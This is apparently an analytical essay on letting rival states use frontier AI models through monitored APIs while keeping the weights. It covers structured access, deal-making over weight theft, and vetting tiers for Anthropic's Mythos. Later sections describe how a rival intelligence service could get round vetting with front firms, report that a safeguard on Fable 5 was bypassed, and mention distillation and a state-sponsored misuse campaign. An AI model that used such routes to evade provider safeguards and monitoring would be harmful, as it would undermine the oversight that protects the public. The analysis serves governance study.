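# Offering Rival States Monitored Access to Frontier AI Models Instead of the Model Weights

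## What it means to offer access and keep the weights

A state whose companies build the most capable AI models can let another state use those models without handing them over. People in the recipient state send requests over a network to models running on computers that the provider state and its companies control. The provider can watch the requests, limit their number and end the service. Supporters hope this arrangement would spread the benefits of AI and give a rival less reason to steal the models. They also expect it to preserve the safeguards (training, filters and account rules) that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The recipient has reasons for caution, since it would come to depend on a competitor that can read its requests and switch off the service. The idea could apply to any pair of rivals, but the current case in 2026 is American models and China.

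### Weights and requests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model answers well and then stored in a file. The research organisation Epoch AI lists one model from the Chinese company Alibaba at 235 billion weights and a larger one at about a trillion. At two bytes per weight, the smaller model's weights take up less than half a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

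Anyone who has the model's weights and enough chips to run them needs nothing more from the developer. They can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or teach it a skill that the developer deliberately left out. They can run it where no outsider sees what they ask, and copy it for others. They also keep it permanently, even if the developer's country later changes its policy.

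A user who reaches the model through an API can do none of this. An API, or application programming interface, lets a user's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive its answers. Each request carries some text and a key that identifies the account. The provider's servers check the key and the account's remaining allowance, and they may filter the text for, say, questions about weapons. The model then computes its reply in tokens, the word fragments in which providers count and bill usage. A second filter may check the reply before it is sent, and the provider can log the whole exchange. Text crosses the border in both directions, but the weights stay where they are. Each request also runs on the provider's chips, which matters to a state that has too few of its own.

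A user with access can still copy some of the model's ability by collecting enough of its answers and training a second model to imitate it. This practice is known as distillation, and American officials already suspect Chinese firms of it.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) sets out the general theory of such arrangements in *Structured Access*. The chapter defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to prevent the user from putting the system to harmful use or escaping the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. Shevlane therefore separates use controls from modification and reproduction controls. Use controls can be part of the software or of the procedure around it. For example, a developer who does not want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training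 data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls, which someone could otherwise remove by retraining the model.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot release just enough of a model to allow good uses while preventing bad ones, because "how to" information has no such midpoint. Microsoft researchers, for example, published the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code that turned its output into text, because the output was often offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full system. Once information is released, the developer also cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. But a model is a tool as well as information, and the developer can let others use the tool in limited ways without giving them the weights.

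The chapter's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI served only through an API and a web page. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others (such as spam) and judged the rest case by case. It could monitor customers, block offenders and change the rules later.

Shevlane had companies, developers and researchers in mind as users, and the scheme suits governments less well. Closing a foreign ministry's account is a diplomatic act, unlike the routine closure of a spammer's. Vetting is also harder, because the provider must either take the recipient state's word about who is using each account or ask for details that few governments would give a rival. The chapter even mentions, as a merit of structured access, that developers could deny it to governments bent on political repression, and officials in Beijing would almost certainly see that this could apply to them.

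Critics complain that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not share out that power either. Each user could do as they like, but nobody would have a say over what the others do. That say has to come from a wider framework of rules around the developer. This is a fair reply to advocates of open release, but it leaves a recipient with only an API contract badly placed, because the provider can withdraw access and the recipient has no vote on the terms. Some proposals for international bodies try to give recipients a vote.

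### From a chat window to a copy of the file

"Access" covers a range of arrangements, and the provider gives up something at each step.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Ask questions in the provider's own product | Accounts, usage limits, filters, logs, the model version and the design of the product |
| API | Build its own software on the model and send requests in bulk | All of the above except the design of the product |
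| Fine-tuning through the API | Have the provider's servers retrain a private version on the recipient's data | The weights of both versions, and approval of the training data and the result |
| Hosting in the recipient's country | Use the model from a data centre on its own soil | Software, encryption keys and staff, for as long as the locks hold; the recipient state has power over the building |
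| Full transfer of the weights | Anything its chips allow | Nothing technical; at most a contract and the supply of later models |

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can be done without exposing the weights. Shevlane describes modification "at arm's length", in which the user proposes a change and the developer vets it before carrying it out. A similar arrangement could let a suspicious recipient inspect a model without having its weights. An outside researcher would upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return only the results. Both procedures require more from the parties than ordinary use does. The provider has to judge how an altered model will behave, and a government that wants a model tuned to its tax records or military logistics has to show a rival the data.

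The provider loses the most control when it moves from offering fine-tuning to hosting the model abroad. Until then, it can end the arrangement by closing accounts. Once the weights are on machines in the recipient's territory, closing accounts is no longer enough, because the provider also relies on physical and digital locks in a place where another state can send in its police. Shevlane surveys locks for software that runs on a user's own hardware. Developers can issue licence keys that expire, encrypt the weights so that the model works only with a secret key in trusted hardware, or make the weights so sensitive that any retraining ruins them. He still calls this "an uphill struggle", even though he was not considering an adversary with an intelligence service. A model in a data centre run by the provider's own staff is more secure than a copy on a customer's computer, though how much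 more depends on who controls the site.

### Where the proposal sits among ways of sharing AI

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) distinguish three kinds of sharing: sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the financial proceeds. Offering access while keeping the weights is one form of the second kind. Dennis and colleagues also count open-source models as a form of access, but open-sourcing a model means releasing its weights.

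Dennis and colleagues find that calls for benefit sharing appeal to at least one of three motives: economic growth and development in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical advantage, which includes winning other states over to common safety rules. They mostly discuss low- and middle-income countries. China is a different sort of recipient, which they name alongside the United States as one of the two main homes of frontier AI companies. An offer to such a rival rests almost entirely on the geopolitical motive, because the provider wants something in return, such as restraint in a dangerous line of development. Self-determination counts against such an offer, because a state that only has access to foreign models has little influence over how they develop.

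Dennis and colleagues also list five ways in which benefit sharing can disappoint:

- it may be redundant, if markets would spread the benefits anyway;
- it may be intractable, because the parties' interests conflict;
- it may increase risks, by spreading dangerous capabilities or by sharpening competition;
- the strategic aims of leading states may limit what they are willing to share;
- a powerful state may use it to coerce a weaker one.

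All five apply to a rival, some with extra force. American export controls on advanced chips exist to slow the spread of AI resources, so an offer of frontier models to China would have to coexist with a policy that has the opposite purpose. Dennis and colleagues observe that the leverage to coerce looks like a defect to those who care about self-determination and may look like an advantage to those with geopolitical aims. Much of the disagreement over access arises because the control that makes the offer safe enough for the provider is also a large part of its downside for the recipient.

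### What a few months' lead is worth

Redundancy is easier to measure than the rest. A state that turns down an offer can still use open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The offer is therefore worth at most the difference between the provider's best model and the best one the recipient can download or build.

Epoch AI measured that difference for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date at which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

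The four-month figure somewhat understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead falls within statistical noise. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed labs do not always release their best systems.

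By the end of October 2026 Epoch AI had published no newer overall figure, but narrower comparisons point to the same range or slightly above it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, from an October result, and about seven months in visual reasoning about furniture assembly, from a September test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models in internal tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker in cyber work than the strongest closed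 American models. A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate from these results.

The figure also roughly measures China's own position, since Chinese companies make the leading open models. Their closed models were no further ahead than their open ones in the spring. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an API, scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 152, a difference well within the margin of error.

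A half-year lead over open models probably matters little for drafting reports or tutoring students. It could matter a lot for finding flaws in software, because whoever finds a flaw first can repair or exploit it before others know. Two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. An offer of access made just after such a jump would be valuable, but would lose value each month as open models caught up. To stay valuable, the offer would have to include the provider's future models, and the recipient would then be relying on the provider's promise to share them.

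The lag also limits what the provider's safeguards can achieve. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. If the American service refuses a request, the recipient can give the same request to a model a few months older, running on its own machines.

### Offers, requests and refusals

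Public reporting up to late November 2026 contains no case in which the United States or Chinese government offered the other access to its frontier models. The closest is a commentator's proposal. *Before parity*, an essay written in the weeks before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, suggested that Washington offer "highly controlled access to Mythos" in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic had given only a select group of institutions access to that model because it was good at breaking software. Systemically important Chinese firms on a negotiated list could have Anthropic's engineers use the model to test their code for vulnerabilities, up to a token cap. This access is narrower than any arrangement in the table above, because the Chinese side would receive results but never operate the model.

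At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and the company refused, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. This evidence of official interest is second-hand, but it is consistent with a later report. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Chinese officials resented Anthropic's refusal to serve China even for ordinary use.

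In June 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and another new model, Fable 5, to anyone who was not a US national (Fortune, 2026). The order could work because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran both models. Neither developers nor governments can cut off access to a model that users have already downloaded.

Talks between the two governments have since covered AI but not access to models. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before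 that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. A customer can use rented chips to train and run its own models out of the provider's sight, which it can't do through a monitored API. A government could therefore in principle restrict chips while offering access to models, but Washington has so far only restricted chips.

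## Whether access would weaken a rival's motive to steal

The provider would offer access in exchange for the rival's promise not to steal the weights or sabotage the projects that produce them, and would end the service if the rival broke that promise. In a more ambitious version, the rival would also hold back its own work on the most dangerous kinds of AI. Either way, the trade works only if the rival values the service more than what it could gain by cheating.

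Without a trade, theft looks likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games that simulate an AI race. In all of them, theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets (the methods developers use to build their models) was one of the most common events. The games are weak evidence of what a government would do, because players face no real consequences for stealing. But they suggest that people who think through a race as participants soon see theft as a good move.

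### Benefits and power

Supporters of such trades distinguish benefit-sharing, which gives the recipient something useful without much changing its power relative to the provider, from power-sharing, which does change it. Monitored access to a frontier model counts as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing would include giving the recipient the weights, unmonitored access to the best models, offensive military technology or a veto over what the provider develops next. The distinction isn't sharp, because even money can shift the balance of power if the sum is large enough and the provider can't take it back.

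The provider can ask for more if it shares power than if it shares only benefits. A rival that promises not to steal gives up an uncertain gain, so benefits might be enough to secure that promise. It would give up far more by promising to stop developing very advanced AI. If China did so, the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology to itself, and China would have given up its own programme for very little. Supporters of benefit-sharing concede that securing such a promise would probably require power-sharing. They suggest a more modest deal for competitors, who would receive narrow models that help defenders more than attackers and in return would halt some high-risk work and commit not to steal the provider's weights. Their example of monitored access to the most advanced general models is an offer to allies.

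*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes payoff tables that help show how much more a rival would give up by making the larger promise. They compare what two states get if each either races towards human-level AI or refrains. In every table, a state that refrains while the other races gets 0, the worst outcome. A laggard that agreed to stop while the leader carried on would be in this position. If it raced too, it would get 2 in the table that represents the case for racing, and 1 in the final table, which takes account of the dangers of a race. Access would have to make up the difference. The tables can't show how large that difference is, because only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, and the paper does not discuss access deals.

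Access would weaken a rival's motive for sabotage less than its motive for theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will not tolerate a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with vastly better systems could dominate them or lose control of those systems. They expect states to disable a threatening project, starting with spying and covert tampering and going as far as cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Benefit-sharing by definition leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, so a state with access would still have these fears and may still want to sabotage the training of its rival's next model.

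Access would not tell the recipient much about that next model either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models the race between AI developers, assumes that others see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A recipient could test the version it was given but would still have to spy to learn what the provider was holding back. Hendrycks and his co-authors put weight theft on the same rung of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training runs. A rival that promised to do neither would give up part of its deterrent, and it would probably want inspections as well as access in return.

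Other proposals put reassurance ahead of access for this reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together. Under this plan, adversaries would probably not be invited to join, but would be offered verifiable commitments and perhaps inspections instead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) mention that benefit-sharing might help states move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement, but list it among the questions that still need research.

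### Trading knowledge for restraint

The most developed theory of such a trade is the game-theoretic model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI over an unlimited number of rounds, and one starts ahead. In each round, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains in every round and the loser suffers a loss. Ordinary knowledge also benefits the state that has it in every round, even after the race ends, and each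 discovery is worth twice as much to the leader if the laggard doesn't have it. At the end of each round, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to the race permanently. The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

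Whether both states prefer this deal to a race depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Lower stakes can make agreement harder. When the loser's loss falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because losing a race would harm it less.

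The result depends on the value of ordinary AI progress. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If it is very high, no gap prevents a race. We can't tell from the model whether China's lag of roughly half a year falls in the workable range, because Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit of research in the real world.

A more serious difficulty is that the leader in this model shares knowledge, which an API does not do. Stafford and Trager mention an API only in a footnote to their discussion of paying the laggard to stay out, as another way to compensate it. When discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is far off, payments can fail where knowledge-sharing succeeds. The leader pulls further ahead while the laggard collects its money and does no research. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not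 race even without the money, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this, so it prefers to start racing shortly before that point. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it begins.

Stafford and Trager do not analyze access, but it resembles payment in that a recipient that closed its laboratories and only sent requests would learn little about building models. Its threat to return to the race would therefore weaken every year. An access deal might still hold, since payment deals do for some parameter values in their model, including some for which knowledge-sharing fails. But the weakening threat is a reason to prefer the modest version of the bargain, in which the rival promises only not to steal. That rival can keep its own laboratories running and can still compete if the provider breaks its promise.

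### When theft stops paying

Stafford and Trager's laggard can do research or abstain, but it can't steal. A simple calculation can show how access would affect that choice. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It uses five quantities:

- W is the value of the stolen weights to the rival.
- A is the value of access.
- p is the chance that an attempted theft succeeds.
- d is the chance that the attempt costs the thief its access.
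- c is the cost of trying.

A rival that keeps its promise has A. A rival that attempts theft pays c and gets W with probability p. Suppose for now that a successful thief has no further use for the access, and that being cut off is equally likely whether the theft succeeds or fails. The thief then benefits from access only if the theft fails and the provider doesn't end the service, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − d). The attempt as a whole is worth pW + (1 − p)(1 − d)A − c. The rival does better to keep its promise when A is greater than this, or after rearranging, when

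A(p + d − pd) > pW − c.

The right side is what theft would be worth to a rival with no access. The left side is the value of the access that the rival risks by trying to steal. If W is 100, p is 0.3 and c is 5, theft is worth 25.

| Situation | Access value at stake | Value of theft | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer of access | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| A = 40, d = 0.5 | 26 | 25 | No, but only just |
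| A = 40, d = 0.1 | 14.8 | 25 | Yes |
| A = 40, d = 0.5, but the rival sees an even chance that the provider will withdraw access anyway | 13 | 25 | Yes |

In the last row, the rival expects to lose the service half the time however well it behaves, so the service is worth only 20 to it and it has much less to lose by stealing. A provider that threatens to cut off access in unrelated disputes, such as those over tariffs, therefore weakens its own protection against theft.

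A value of 0.5 for d is also harder to reach than it looks, because the provider has to notice the attempt, trace it to the rival government and then end the service. If it notices 80% of attempts, correctly attributes 70% of those and ends the service in 90% of the cases it attributes, d is about 0.5. The last step may be the weakest. Ending the service would also end whatever restraint the provider was getting in return, so it might well ignore an attempt that failed.

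The speed of detection also matters, because a rival caught two years after stealing the weights has had both the weights and the service in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a similar temptation in a game between two states, that of making a secret advance that brings benefits later. Monitoring curbs that temptation, and how well it does so depends on how quickly the other side can detect the advance and respond.

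Stolen weights are a copy of one model at one date, so they would lose value as open-weight models caught up, and the thief would have to steal again to keep its lead. Access that included future models would keep its value for longer, which would weaken the motive to steal. However, a skilled thief could slow the stolen model's loss of value by training it further or studying how it was built.

### What access cannot replace

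The calculation set A at 40% of W. For some purposes, such as tutoring or office software, a monitored service might be worth nearly as much as the weights, or even more, since the provider supplies the chips and keeps the model up to date. For other purposes, it would be worth almost nothing:

- **Secrecy.** The provider can read the requests. An intelligence service would not paste intercepted messages into a rival's website, and a ministry might not want its economic plans there either.
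- **Military use.** The provider would probably forbid it. Even if it didn't, no general staff would want weapons or logistics that the enemy could switch off on the first day of a war.
- **Retraining.** A state that wanted to remove the safeguards or train on secret data would need the weights, because fine-tuning through an API leaves the provider a say.
- **Independence.** Access lasts only as long as the provider allows.

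These are largely the purposes for which a state would steal a model rather than buy access to it. The agencies best able to steal one are therefore likely to value access least. A government might still overrule them if losing access would do enough harm to its companies and hospitals, but its leaders would have to put civilian benefits ahead of what the security services want.

New hardware might close part of the gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a proposed design for AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on their use. A leading state could place its model on such chips belonging to another state. The other state could then use the model privately, and the provider could not revoke that access. However, the other state could not alter the model, spread it further or remove its safeguards. A companion paper, *International Security Applications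 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that the provider could charge a market price for this access.

This would meet much of the demand for secrecy and independence, though not for retraining. But it would also remove the penalty for theft, because the provider couldn't withdraw access and d would be 0. If privacy and permanence doubled the value of access from 40 to 80, the left side of the inequality would be 80 × 0.3, or 24. That is less than 25, so theft would again be worthwhile. The provider could restore some of the penalty by making access to the current model irrevocable while keeping the right to withhold later models. It would then have to convince the recipient that it would withhold them only in response to cheating.

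### Taking the access and stealing as well

A rival government could easily use both the service and stolen weights, contrary to the inequality's assumption that a successful thief no longer needs access. It could run everyday work on the provider's chips and save its own, scarcer chips for running the stolen copy on anything secret.

Access and theft would then be complements. A successful theft no longer makes the service redundant, so the thief loses its access only if the provider cuts it off. The access value at stake falls from A(p + d − pd) to dA. With A at 40 and d at 0.5, that is 20 instead of 26, so the rival gains more from a theft worth 25 than it stands to lose. To deter that theft, the provider would need to raise d above 0.625 or make access worth more than 50. Access narrowly deterred theft in the earlier case only because that case assumed the stolen weights would replace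 the service, and a determined rival has no reason to limit itself to one or the other.

Access might also make theft easier. An arrangement between governments would probably involve technical liaison staff, special accounts and dedicated connections, each of which an attacker could target. If this raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.35, theft is worth 30. Even on the original assumption that a thief has no further use for access, the left side rises only to 27, so theft is the better option. Good design could keep the service well away from the machines that store the weights for training, but the machines that answer requests need a copy of the weights too.

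Stafford and Trager study a similar kind of cheating, in which the laggard accepts the leader's technology and does secret research on the side. This is fairly safe for the laggard, which may win the race if the research succeeds and otherwise keeps receiving technology and falls no further behind. With some parameter values in their model, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader expects it and never agrees to share. With other values, the laggard stays honest even though the leader can't see its research, because the research is expensive, the breakthrough is distant, or an accident would probably cause harm and reveal the research.

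These reasons to stay honest don't apply well to weight theft. Copying a finished model costs far less than a research programme, and the thief doesn't have to wait for a distant breakthrough or run risky experiments that might expose it. A laggard that considers secret research too expensive could still find theft worthwhile.

Rewarding rivals for restraint also creates a bargaining problem, because a state can demand more by becoming more threatening. Supporters of benefit-sharing recognise this danger for AI development, where a state promised a reward for slowing down could speed up first. The same could happen with espionage, since a government that had just broken into an American laboratory would have a stronger case for a reward than one that had never tried.

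### How much partial substitution helps

Supporters can reply that access doesn't have to satisfy every motive for theft to be useful. When d is only 0.1, the rival would still gain from theft, but its net gain falls from 25 to 10.2. A government that has to choose between several intelligence targets might then choose another one.

Access also reduces how much security the provider needs. With the same W and c but no access on offer, the provider has to push the chance of successful theft below 5% before an attempt stops being worthwhile. With access worth 40 and a d of 0.1, the threshold rises to about 14%, or to 9% if the rival would go on using the service after a successful theft. All three targets are hard to meet against a capable intelligence service, but 9% is easier than 5%. The reply is strongest when the provider treats access as an addition to security. If the provider relaxed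 its defences because the rival had signed an agreement, p would rise and the benefit would soon disappear.

Even if the provider is certain to catch and punish every attempt, the rival can lose no more than A in access value. With A at 40, p at 0.3 and c at 5, access can't deter theft once the weights are worth more than 150 to the rival. Access could plausibly deter theft of a model that is mainly useful in offices and laboratories. It would do little to protect a model that the rival's generals believed could decide a war, which is the one the provider would most want to keep.

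## Setting who may use which model, and how much

How much a rival would lose if its access were withdrawn depends on what the access includes. It could mean a few dozen engineers using a slow, heavily filtered model, or an entire civil service using the newest one. Supporters of benefit-sharing have listed the settings a provider could adjust. The provider could offer a general or narrow model, and either the newest version or one a few generations old. It could decide what the model refuses, how fast it runs, how many copies run at once and how much to reveal about its design. It could also choose how closely to monitor the recipient and how easy the service is to withdraw.

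That list omits who may use the model and for what purpose. Each request is checked against these two terms before a model starts work on it, at a set speed and with whatever tools it has.

### Named users

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the users of Mythos Preview one organisation at a time. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Even the US Treasury had to scramble for access, according to Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

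In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers. A red team here is a group that attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
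| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, and building the tools and exploits for them | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the upper two tiers, it must attest that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use. It can add users only from the team named in its application. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and it must apply separately to serve clients. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

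For an American company, applying is mostly paperwork. A Chinese grid operator applying on the same terms would have to tell a rival state who leads its testing team and roughly how many people work on it. For the top tier, it would also have to explain to the US government which test attacks on the grid it could not carry out with a lower tier.

### Which foreign users got in

Foreign institutions took an interest within weeks of the April launch. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. A Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume Singapore would always get new models early. Anthropic proposed to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and the supply of computing power, where every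 foreign user competes with American ones for the same chips.

Britain had better access to Mythos than most countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive said in April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week. It is unclear how much of that plan was carried out. At the start of June, the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* described Britain's AISI as the only non-American group known to have had access until recently.

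On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times named Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. NATO also got access, as did ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had identified ENISA as the first EU agency to get access.

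Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the partners were chosen by how much damage an attack on their code could do. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. China's largest banks and telephone companies would easily meet that criterion. But the newspaper's list does not include China, and every country on it is on reasonably good terms with Washington. Nationality seems to have mattered at least as much as the published criterion.

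La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that the request for Mythos that Anthropic refused in Singapore was not an official Chinese demand, though such conversations often prepare the way for formal diplomacy. The request alarmed officials on the US National Security Council.

Ten days after the June expansion, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone because of a US government order against foreign access. The government then took over part of the vetting. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government approved more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees could use it too, but companies not on the list still faced licensing restrictions.

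OpenAI was also restricting its models. It had set up Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for security researchers using GPT-5.5. When it launched GPT-5.6 in June, the government validated each customer, according to AFP's *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". OpenAI appears to have kept its cyber service separate after releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists OpenAI's cybersecurity score under a different name, GPT-6 Cyber.

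*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises companies and governments for sorting users into tiers without common published criteria or any recourse for those they turned away. Anthropic's October rules partly address this by specifying the evidence each kind of applicant needs. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. A rival government would probably want the list of users written into the agreement, so that neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could shorten it later.

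### Why a government is harder to vet than a company

Checks on a company work because much of the evidence comes from outside the company. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or a public credit for a flaw it discovered. A company's own red team needs something like a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of an annual report. Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently.

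It requires less from a government red team. The team gives its name, its leader and its approximate size, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supplies one more item, which can be a redacted internal report. A government could write all of this itself. That matters little with an ally, because its embassy can vouch for the team and it has a relationship to protect. With a rival, the provider would have to rely solely on the word of the state it was trying to check.

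A rival state also issues passports and keeps the company register. If its intelligence service wanted accounts that the agreement reserved for hospitals and banks, it could register a security firm, wait the year that Anthropic requires of smaller firms, and staff the firm with competent testers under new names. The documents would be genuine, so the provider would find nothing wrong with them.

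The provider could make this harder by requiring evidence from abroad, such as an overseas stock listing or long-standing customers in other countries. But that would favour large exporters over the hospitals and local utilities that may need the help most.

Unwanted users have gained access to models without any agreement. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that, in late 2025, used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), American authorities also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, though they may have been mistaken.

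A provider can verify who a user is and still not know what the user will do with the model. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and several other uses in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose, but a competent intelligence officer would not state one. If an American company lied about its purpose, Anthropic could sue it, and the company's own employees might report it. A foreign ministry of state security is unlikely to face either consequence, and the provider could not send auditors into the ministry to see where the answers went. Even if a bank used the service as promised, its government might later order it to hand over everything it had found.

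Purpose limits are still useful when the request reveals the purpose. For example, a filter can block instructions for wiping a power company's computers, whoever asks for them. A filter is much less useful when a permitted task and a forbidden one begin with the same question, as they often do in computer security.

### Which model

A provider could avoid some of these difficulties by offering a narrow model for a field such as medicine or supply chains. A narrow model is easier to test before release, but the recipient gets only the uses the provider thought of. It is also hard to offer a strong programming assistant that is weak at hacking. Anthropic, for example, did not build Mythos Preview as a cyber model, and attributes its skill at finding software flaws to its general ability in coding and reasoning.

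The alternative is to serve a general model with safeguards. In early June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had built cyber safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to everyone. Within about a week it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The government issued its order three days later, partly because officials believed someone had found a way around one of the safeguards.

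Anthropic has kept the two-version approach. Fable 5.2 is on general release, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. The company's own tests suggest that most users lose little by using Fable. It scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. A rival state's universities would hardly notice the difference, but its security researchers would, because the safeguards are meant to block much of their work.

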